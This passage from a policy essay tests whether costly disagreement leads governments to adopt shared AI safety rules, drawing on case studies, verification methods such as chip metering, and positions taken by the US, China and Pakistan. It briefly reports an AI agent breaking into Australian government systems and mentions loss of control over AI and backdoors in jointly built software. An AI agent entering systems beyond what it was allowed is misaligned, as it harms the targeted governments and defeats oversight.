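These arguments justify more effort than governments are making, but they don't remove the main disagreements. Better translation would not resolve the dispute over China's use of ethnic recognition against minorities, and Gabbott acknowledges that Chinese practice falls well short of its stated commitment to human dignity. Her essay also dates from the Biden administration, when the White House and Chinese bodies both promised to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The White House has since criticized some rules meant to prevent it.

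A narrower approach may work better. Chin and colleagues, whose work received funding from the Chinese AI company SenseTime, suggest that developers disclose how their systems work and let each buyer judge them by its own principles. The developer of the recruitment software could publish how often it recommends similarly qualified men and women, using a method that several governments accept. A buyer in Paris might reject the software and one in Texas might buy it, without either paying for a separate test. Job applicants in a country with no AI regulator could use the same figures to challenge an employer.

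## Testing the argument that costly disagreement produces shared rules

Privacy laws and bans on sexual deepfakes have spread quickly, so governments don't simply agree about safety and disagree about everything else. This is awkward for the common explanation of shared safety norms, which is that governments agree where disagreement would cost them most. Written out in full, the explanation has five premises:

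1. Some harms from AI and cloud systems cross borders.
2. Governments recognise this.
3. Agreeing on a rule costs them less than not agreeing.
4. They can check well enough whether others comply.
5. They can agree on what to do without agreeing on values.

If a safety norm passes all five tests, governments should be able to share it. The claim that safety norms will converge before ethics and privacy rules also requires most of those rules to fail at least one test.

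### Do the harms cross borders?

In May 2017, the malicious program WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) puts the damage at £92 million for Britain's National Health Service and about $8 billion worldwide. AI agents can cross borders just as easily as WannaCry, which wasn't an AI system. An OpenAI agent did so when it got into Australian government systems.

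Most governments also have little say over the systems that might harm them. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel estimates the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

But a harm can cross borders without creating a need for shared rules, because countries can sometimes protect themselves. Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that the attack exploited, but many hospitals hadn't installed it. A government that made its hospitals update their software would have avoided most of the damage, whatever other governments did.

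An epidemic is much harder to keep out. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Any estimate of how much an AI model would help someone start an epidemic is still a forecast, but the disease would almost certainly spread.

The premise that safety harms cross borders is therefore true, but it doesn't set safety apart, since stolen health records and fake nude pictures cross borders too. Shared rules matter most when a country can't protect itself alone.

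### Will governments act before a disaster?

Governments can recognise a danger and still care more about something else. Many say they are worried about AI. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reports that 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called in September 2026 for a global body to oversee it. Before the UN's Geneva dialogue in July, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions on what it should cover. Tanner and her co-authors note that governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A ministry with few chips or engineers may reasonably worry more about missing out on AI than about restricting it.

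Wilkinson and her colleagues, writing for the London policy institute Chatham House, think this will be hard to change without a crisis. They think rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. They suggest that a financial collapse, the misuse of autonomous weapons or the loss of control over an AI system could have that effect.

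A crisis can change a government's decision by changing its estimate of a danger, even if the danger itself stays the same. Suppose a shared safeguard costs a country $3 billion a year and prevents a disaster that would cost it $1 trillion. If the government thinks the disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, and the safeguard looks too expensive. A disaster elsewhere might lead the government to raise its estimate to 1%. The expected loss would then be $10 billion a year, and the government would want the safeguard.

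Two past crises partly support the argument. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the 1986 Chernobyl accident with producing binding nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, so governments had somewhere to negotiate. The financial crisis of 2007–08 wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset value and hit all the major economies at once. Governments responded by creating the Financial Stability Board and agreeing on the Basel III rules for how much capital banks must hold. They again relied mostly on existing institutions, such as central banks and the G20.

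WannaCry and COVID-19 fit the theory less well. After WannaCry, Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act. The researchers also credit the attack with clarifying that hospitals are off limits to state hackers, though governments had drawn up the relevant UN norms by 2015, two years before the attack. The pandemic did far more damage than either Chernobyl or the banking crisis, and the World Health Organization already existed to coordinate a response. Governments still mostly chose their own policies, with Sweden relying on voluntary measures while China confined people to their homes.

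A crisis is therefore not enough to produce shared rules, and governments sometimes cooperate without one. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, although no AI had come close to launching any. When the United States and China announced their channel for AI incidents in September 2026, there had been some AI break-ins but no AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl. These steps show that governments can act on a forecast when the precautions require little sacrifice. They are consistent with the Chatham House view, which mainly concerns binding rules and allows for limited cooperation in narrow areas.

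An AI disaster might also push rivals apart. The researchers expect the best results from a crisis that harms all the major powers alike and has a cause that experts understand. If an American AI agent shut down hospitals in Shanghai, only China would suffer, and engineers might need weeks to establish that it was an accident. Beijing might well impose sanctions instead of negotiating a treaty.

Governments can make agreement more likely by preparing for a disaster. Wilkinson and her co-authors recommend drafting agreements in advance, including a list of unacceptable risks, and giving national AI institutes formal emergency duties. Public attention fades, so negotiators who begin drafting after a disaster may finish too late.

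### The price of cooperating with a rival

A government that takes the danger seriously may still decide that working with a rival is worse. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four risks that could deter it from cooperating.

Safety research may make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on human ratings, for example, makes them better behaved but also more useful. Cooperation may also help a rival more than it helps the government itself, particularly if the government's own companies are ahead. It may expose secrets that have little to do with AI, since a realistic test of whether a model could attack a power grid requires detailed knowledge of the grid. And a rival may use its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software the two countries develop together.

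The researchers then assess four kinds of joint work.

| Joint work | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Finding ways to confirm how much computing power a training run used | One side hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance, or inspectors learn how a data centre is guarded |
| Shared protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Governments or companies steer the standard to suit themselves |
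| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing centre for safety research | One side uses it to develop more dangerous models |
| Evaluations | Testing models together | Testers reveal methods that make a model more capable, or secrets about what it might attack |

Bucknall and colleagues think verification research and shared protocols are easier for rivals to cooperate on than the other two areas. Verification mostly confirms claims a developer has already made, so it needn't reveal anything new about how to build a model. Protocols are mostly a written record of what everyone already knows.

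Evaluations are riskier because testers try to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found, for instance, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some products. If American testers showed Chinese colleagues a similar trick that raised a model's score on a hacking test from 40% to 60%, Chinese developers could use it too.

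Careful design can reduce the risks. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another's unarmed planes photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Each country therefore knew in advance how much the others would see. Rivals could likewise develop verification software in public and pay outsiders to find hidden flaws. They could also choose less sensitive subjects for joint tests, such as how often models state falsehoods.

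The ranking is little guide to what each kind of work would achieve, because the researchers deliberately left benefits for later study. One reason rivals give up little by adopting shared protocols may be that the protocols change so little. Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident gives nothing away, but it doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. The joint work that would do most to prevent a disaster may also require rivals to give up the most.

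### Washington's objection to global control

The Trump administration thinks agreement would mean giving up much of the benefit of AI. In June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction" but should look for opportunity (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). At the UN in September, President Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" for AI and said he wouldn't stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution" (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

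Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the Security Council a fuller version that week. He saw no reason to pause AI development or confine it within new global structures, and thought countries should build their own ability to understand and use AI. He also said international dialogue must not drift towards global governance, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

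The economic side of this argument is worth taking seriously. Even Daron Acemoglu, one of the most cautious forecasters among economists, expects AI to raise productivity by around 0.5% over ten years. In a $30 trillion economy, that would be worth about $150 billion a year by the end of that period. Officials who expect another industrial revolution will put the cost of a slow international approval process far higher.

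But the administration's objection is to global control, and most of the norms that governments might share don't need a global authority. The administration agreed to a channel with Beijing for AI incidents, and Treasury Secretary Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. It also leads Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals that had 24 signatories after its June summit. The administration evidently accepts international agreements when it can choose the partners and keep its freedom to act. That leaves room for warnings and common technical formats, but much less for an inspectorate that could stop an American company from releasing a model.

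Other governments can't easily work around Washington. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, points out that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with Xi Jinping's position. China isn't opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But the United States has three quarters of the computing power in the UN panel's count, so being outnumbered matters little to it. China also risks little by supporting oversight as long as the United States blocks any agreement. Wilkinson and her colleagues doubt that Beijing could accept inspections that gave outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods, so China might turn out to oppose a serious proposal too.

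### Pakistan's warning about exclusion

Pakistan's government fears that countries leading in AI could use safety rules to keep their lead. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council in September that a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion if a few countries set the pace of AI while restrictions held others back. He said everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so decisions about those risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals" (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026).

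Dar also praised the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed in 2025. Its founding members include Pakistan, China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Serbia, according to Aaj News' *Pakistan becomes founding member of global AI cooperation body*. Pakistan's foreign ministry has stressed fair access to AI and help for poorer countries to build their own capacity. WAICO's standards, priorities and internal rules are still evolving, according to PIDE (2026), a Pakistani research institute. Nobody can yet tell whether it will become a rival to Western rule-making or a way for its members to join common rules.

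The fear of exclusion is reasonable, because a safety rule can shut out small developers even if nobody intends it to. If every new model needed a $2 million test before release, a start-up in Lahore with a $5 million budget would have to spend 40% of it on the test. For a company that spends $1 billion on a model, the same test would add 0.2% to the cost. The US government has also used safety arguments to justify limits on who may buy or rent advanced chips.

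One reply is that safety helps poorer countries develop. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) argues that investment in safety and security supports lasting innovation in emerging economies. A hospital may be more willing to adopt a model that someone has tested in its patients' language. But this works only if the country has access to the model and people with the expertise to test it, and that access and expertise are largely what Pakistan is asking for.

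Rule-makers can meet much of the objection by limiting the costly duties to frontier models, which would exempt the start-up in Lahore, and by paying for training and shared tests. Pakistan has also shown it will support a safety norm that takes no technology away from it. In November, its UN ambassador told the Security Council that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under human control, and that nobody should use AI to target the systems that command those weapons. Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres took the same view of nuclear decisions at that meeting.

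### Two ways to check compliance

A large enough penalty can deter cheating even if checks miss some violations. The difficulty is catching enough violations without exposing military or commercial secrets.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* concludes that current techniques for understanding models' inner workings aren't reliable enough for inspectors to tell whether a model is safe. It describes checking how much computing power a developer uses, and where, as more promising, since advanced chips are physical objects and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of them.

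One method relies on reports from the companies that supply computing power. A developer would have to notify its government, or an international body, before training a highly capable model. The cloud provider would confirm that the developer had done so before letting it use enough chips for the training run. An unannounced run would then require both companies to break the rules.

This could work well when a government wants to supervise its own developers, and it would require little beyond the customer checks that researchers have already proposed for cloud providers. It would work much less well between rival governments. The Chinese government could tell a Chinese provider to keep a training run secret, and the American government could do the same with an American one. A developer could also rent chips in a country outside the system.

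The other method puts the check into the hardware, so nobody has to trust the provider. Countries could fit existing chips with meters that record how much power they use and how much data passes between them, and that reveal any tampering. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so the 60,000 chips in the earlier example would draw about 42 megawatts for three months. If a government had declared the site idle, the readings would show that the declaration was false. But they couldn't show what the chips were computing, or whether the developer had tested its model for help with biological weapons.

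The sealed-off area in some newer chips can also test a secret model on secret questions. The developer supplies the model, the tester supplies the questions, and the chip runs a program that both have inspected and agreed on, revealing only the final score. This addresses China's worry about exposing model weights. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that the protection probably wouldn't withstand every attack by a state, and states would be the ones using it. Rivals could instead build and guard a neutral data centre together for the most sensitive tests.

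Any hardware system also has to cover the chips that a government would most like to hide, but smuggled chips carry no meters. Each side would also have to check the devices for backdoors planted by the other. Among the experts the board consulted, the optimists thought such a system might cost tens of millions of dollars and take two years to reach production at scale, while the pessimists thought it was impossible. No two rival governments are publicly known to have tried such a system on frontier AI, so the disagreement is unresolved.

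Better verification would make the most difference to limits on large training runs. A common format for reporting outages doesn't need verification, and metering chips couldn't show whether a drone chose its own target.

### Do national stories get in the way?

In *How national narratives drive AI policy*, Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) attribute governments' disagreements about AI to national narratives, which they define as collective stories, rooted in history, about a people's identity and what its government should do about technology. They argue that these narratives shape what each government counts as a benefit or a harm, and that clashes between them hinder cooperation among the United States, China and the EU.

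China's national AI plan links AI to "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts this sense of mission with the Western tendency to present AI as a set of risks to contain. A study described by BISA, the British International Studies Association, compared 81 official American, Chinese and European documents and treats such stories as shaping policy, not just describing it.

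If this argument is taken to its limit, even technical agreements could fail. American and Chinese scientists might use the same test to measure how much a model helps someone make a chemical weapon, and get the same score. An official who sees AI as a race might then ask how many months a safeguard would delay development, while one who sees it as a national mission might ask whether a delay would hold the country back. The two governments would still lack a shared rule. They might not even share the measurement, because a government's view of AI also influences which dangers its scientists study.

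Yang and colleagues don't go that far. They would like policymakers to understand one another's narratives, but as a more practical alternative they recommend looking for narrow technical areas where countries need the same thing. National narratives are also less fixed than the argument suggests. The documents in the BISA study end in mid-2023, before the first AI safety summit, and American policy has since contained at least two narratives at once. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) describes one for slowing AI down through global rules and another for keeping American companies ahead. It also argues that seeking global rules, which would need China's cooperation, is incoherent while trying to deny China advanced chips.

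### Different rules that do the same job

*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, offers a more hopeful reply. It argues that different rules can do the same job, which it calls functional equivalence. The study covers 327 documents from the African Union, the G20, APEC in the Asia-Pacific and ASEAN in South-East Asia. To reduce bias, APEC favours trying out systems under a regulator's supervision, ASEAN asks for safeguards when a system goes into use, and the G20 wants more varied training data. On transparency, ASEAN wants people to know when an AI system is involved in a decision, while APEC relies more on officials to decide where such systems are appropriate.

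Governments can use functional equivalence as a test for mutual recognition. One country might require an independent audit before a model's release, while another has a government laboratory test it. If each method stops nine out of ten dangerous models, a third country can reasonably accept either. But if the laboratory stops only five, the methods aren't equivalent, even if the two countries' laws look similar.

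The Bennett School's evidence doesn't include that kind of measurement. The researchers compared official texts, so they can show that four organisations want to reduce bias but not that their methods reduce it equally. They also apply the idea too loosely to data. APEC wants data to move freely across borders, while the African Union wants states to control data on their territory. Turobov and colleagues call these approaches functionally equivalent because each suits its members' needs. Even if each does, a hospital that needs to send records abroad would find them very different.

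Their results also raise a problem for the claim that governments will agree on safety first. The four organisations shared ten priorities, including digital transformation, education, gender equality and climate policy. None was specifically about preventing AI disasters, and only three of the four organisations prioritised cybersecurity. Governments can list the same priorities much more easily than they can adopt common duties, but those outside the US-China rivalry seem to have agreed mostly on development and inclusion.

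*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) goes further, arguing that similar policies that governments reach separately should last longer than negotiated ones, because they don't depend on good relations or on who is in office. Bias policy is a counterexample, because the overlap between Washington and Beijing shrank after one American election. Separate policies probably last only while each government still has its own reasons for them. If so, human control of nuclear weapons, which both governments want anyway, should last longer than a safeguard that each would drop if it thought the other had.

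### Which premises hold

Two of the argument's premises hold. Serious harms cross borders, and governments can share a narrow rule while disagreeing about values, as the United States and China did on nuclear weapons. But neither premise applies only to safety. Governments with very different ideas about dignity have banned sexual deepfakes, so governments can also agree on an ethics rule without agreeing on the values behind it.

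The premises about how much governments must give up and how compliance is checked hold only for some norms. Governments give up little by exchanging warnings about AI incidents, using a common format for outage reports or keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and these norms are useful without much policing. A common limit on how much a model may help with biological weapons would require a far greater sacrifice, because a government might have to stop its own company from releasing a product. An army that keeps humans in control of all major military action may lose battles as a result, and its rivals can't easily check whether it complies. Customer checks at cloud providers could be affordable if they applied to everyone, but Washington has tied them to holding China back.

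Governments recognise that AI can cause harm across borders, but whether this leads them to agree is untested. So far, they have mostly agreed on rules that were easy to adopt rather than those that would prevent the greatest losses. They are closer to agreeing on common forms for reporting outages than on a common limit on the biological help AI can give, although incompatible forms mainly waste regulators' time and the lack of a limit could contribute to an epidemic. How easy a rule is to adopt therefore seems to predict agreement better than how much harm disagreement could do.

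This pattern rests on a handful of cases, and the countries differ from case to case. Banking regulators in Europe trust one another far more than the United States trusts China, and that alone could explain the progress on outage forms. A fairer test would follow the same two governments over several years and record in advance how much they would lose without each rule and how much each would have to give up for it. If the United States and China accepted a rule that required major concessions, such as a common limit on help with biological weapons, before a disaster forced them to, that would be the best evidence yet that the harm from disagreeing can lead rivals to agree.
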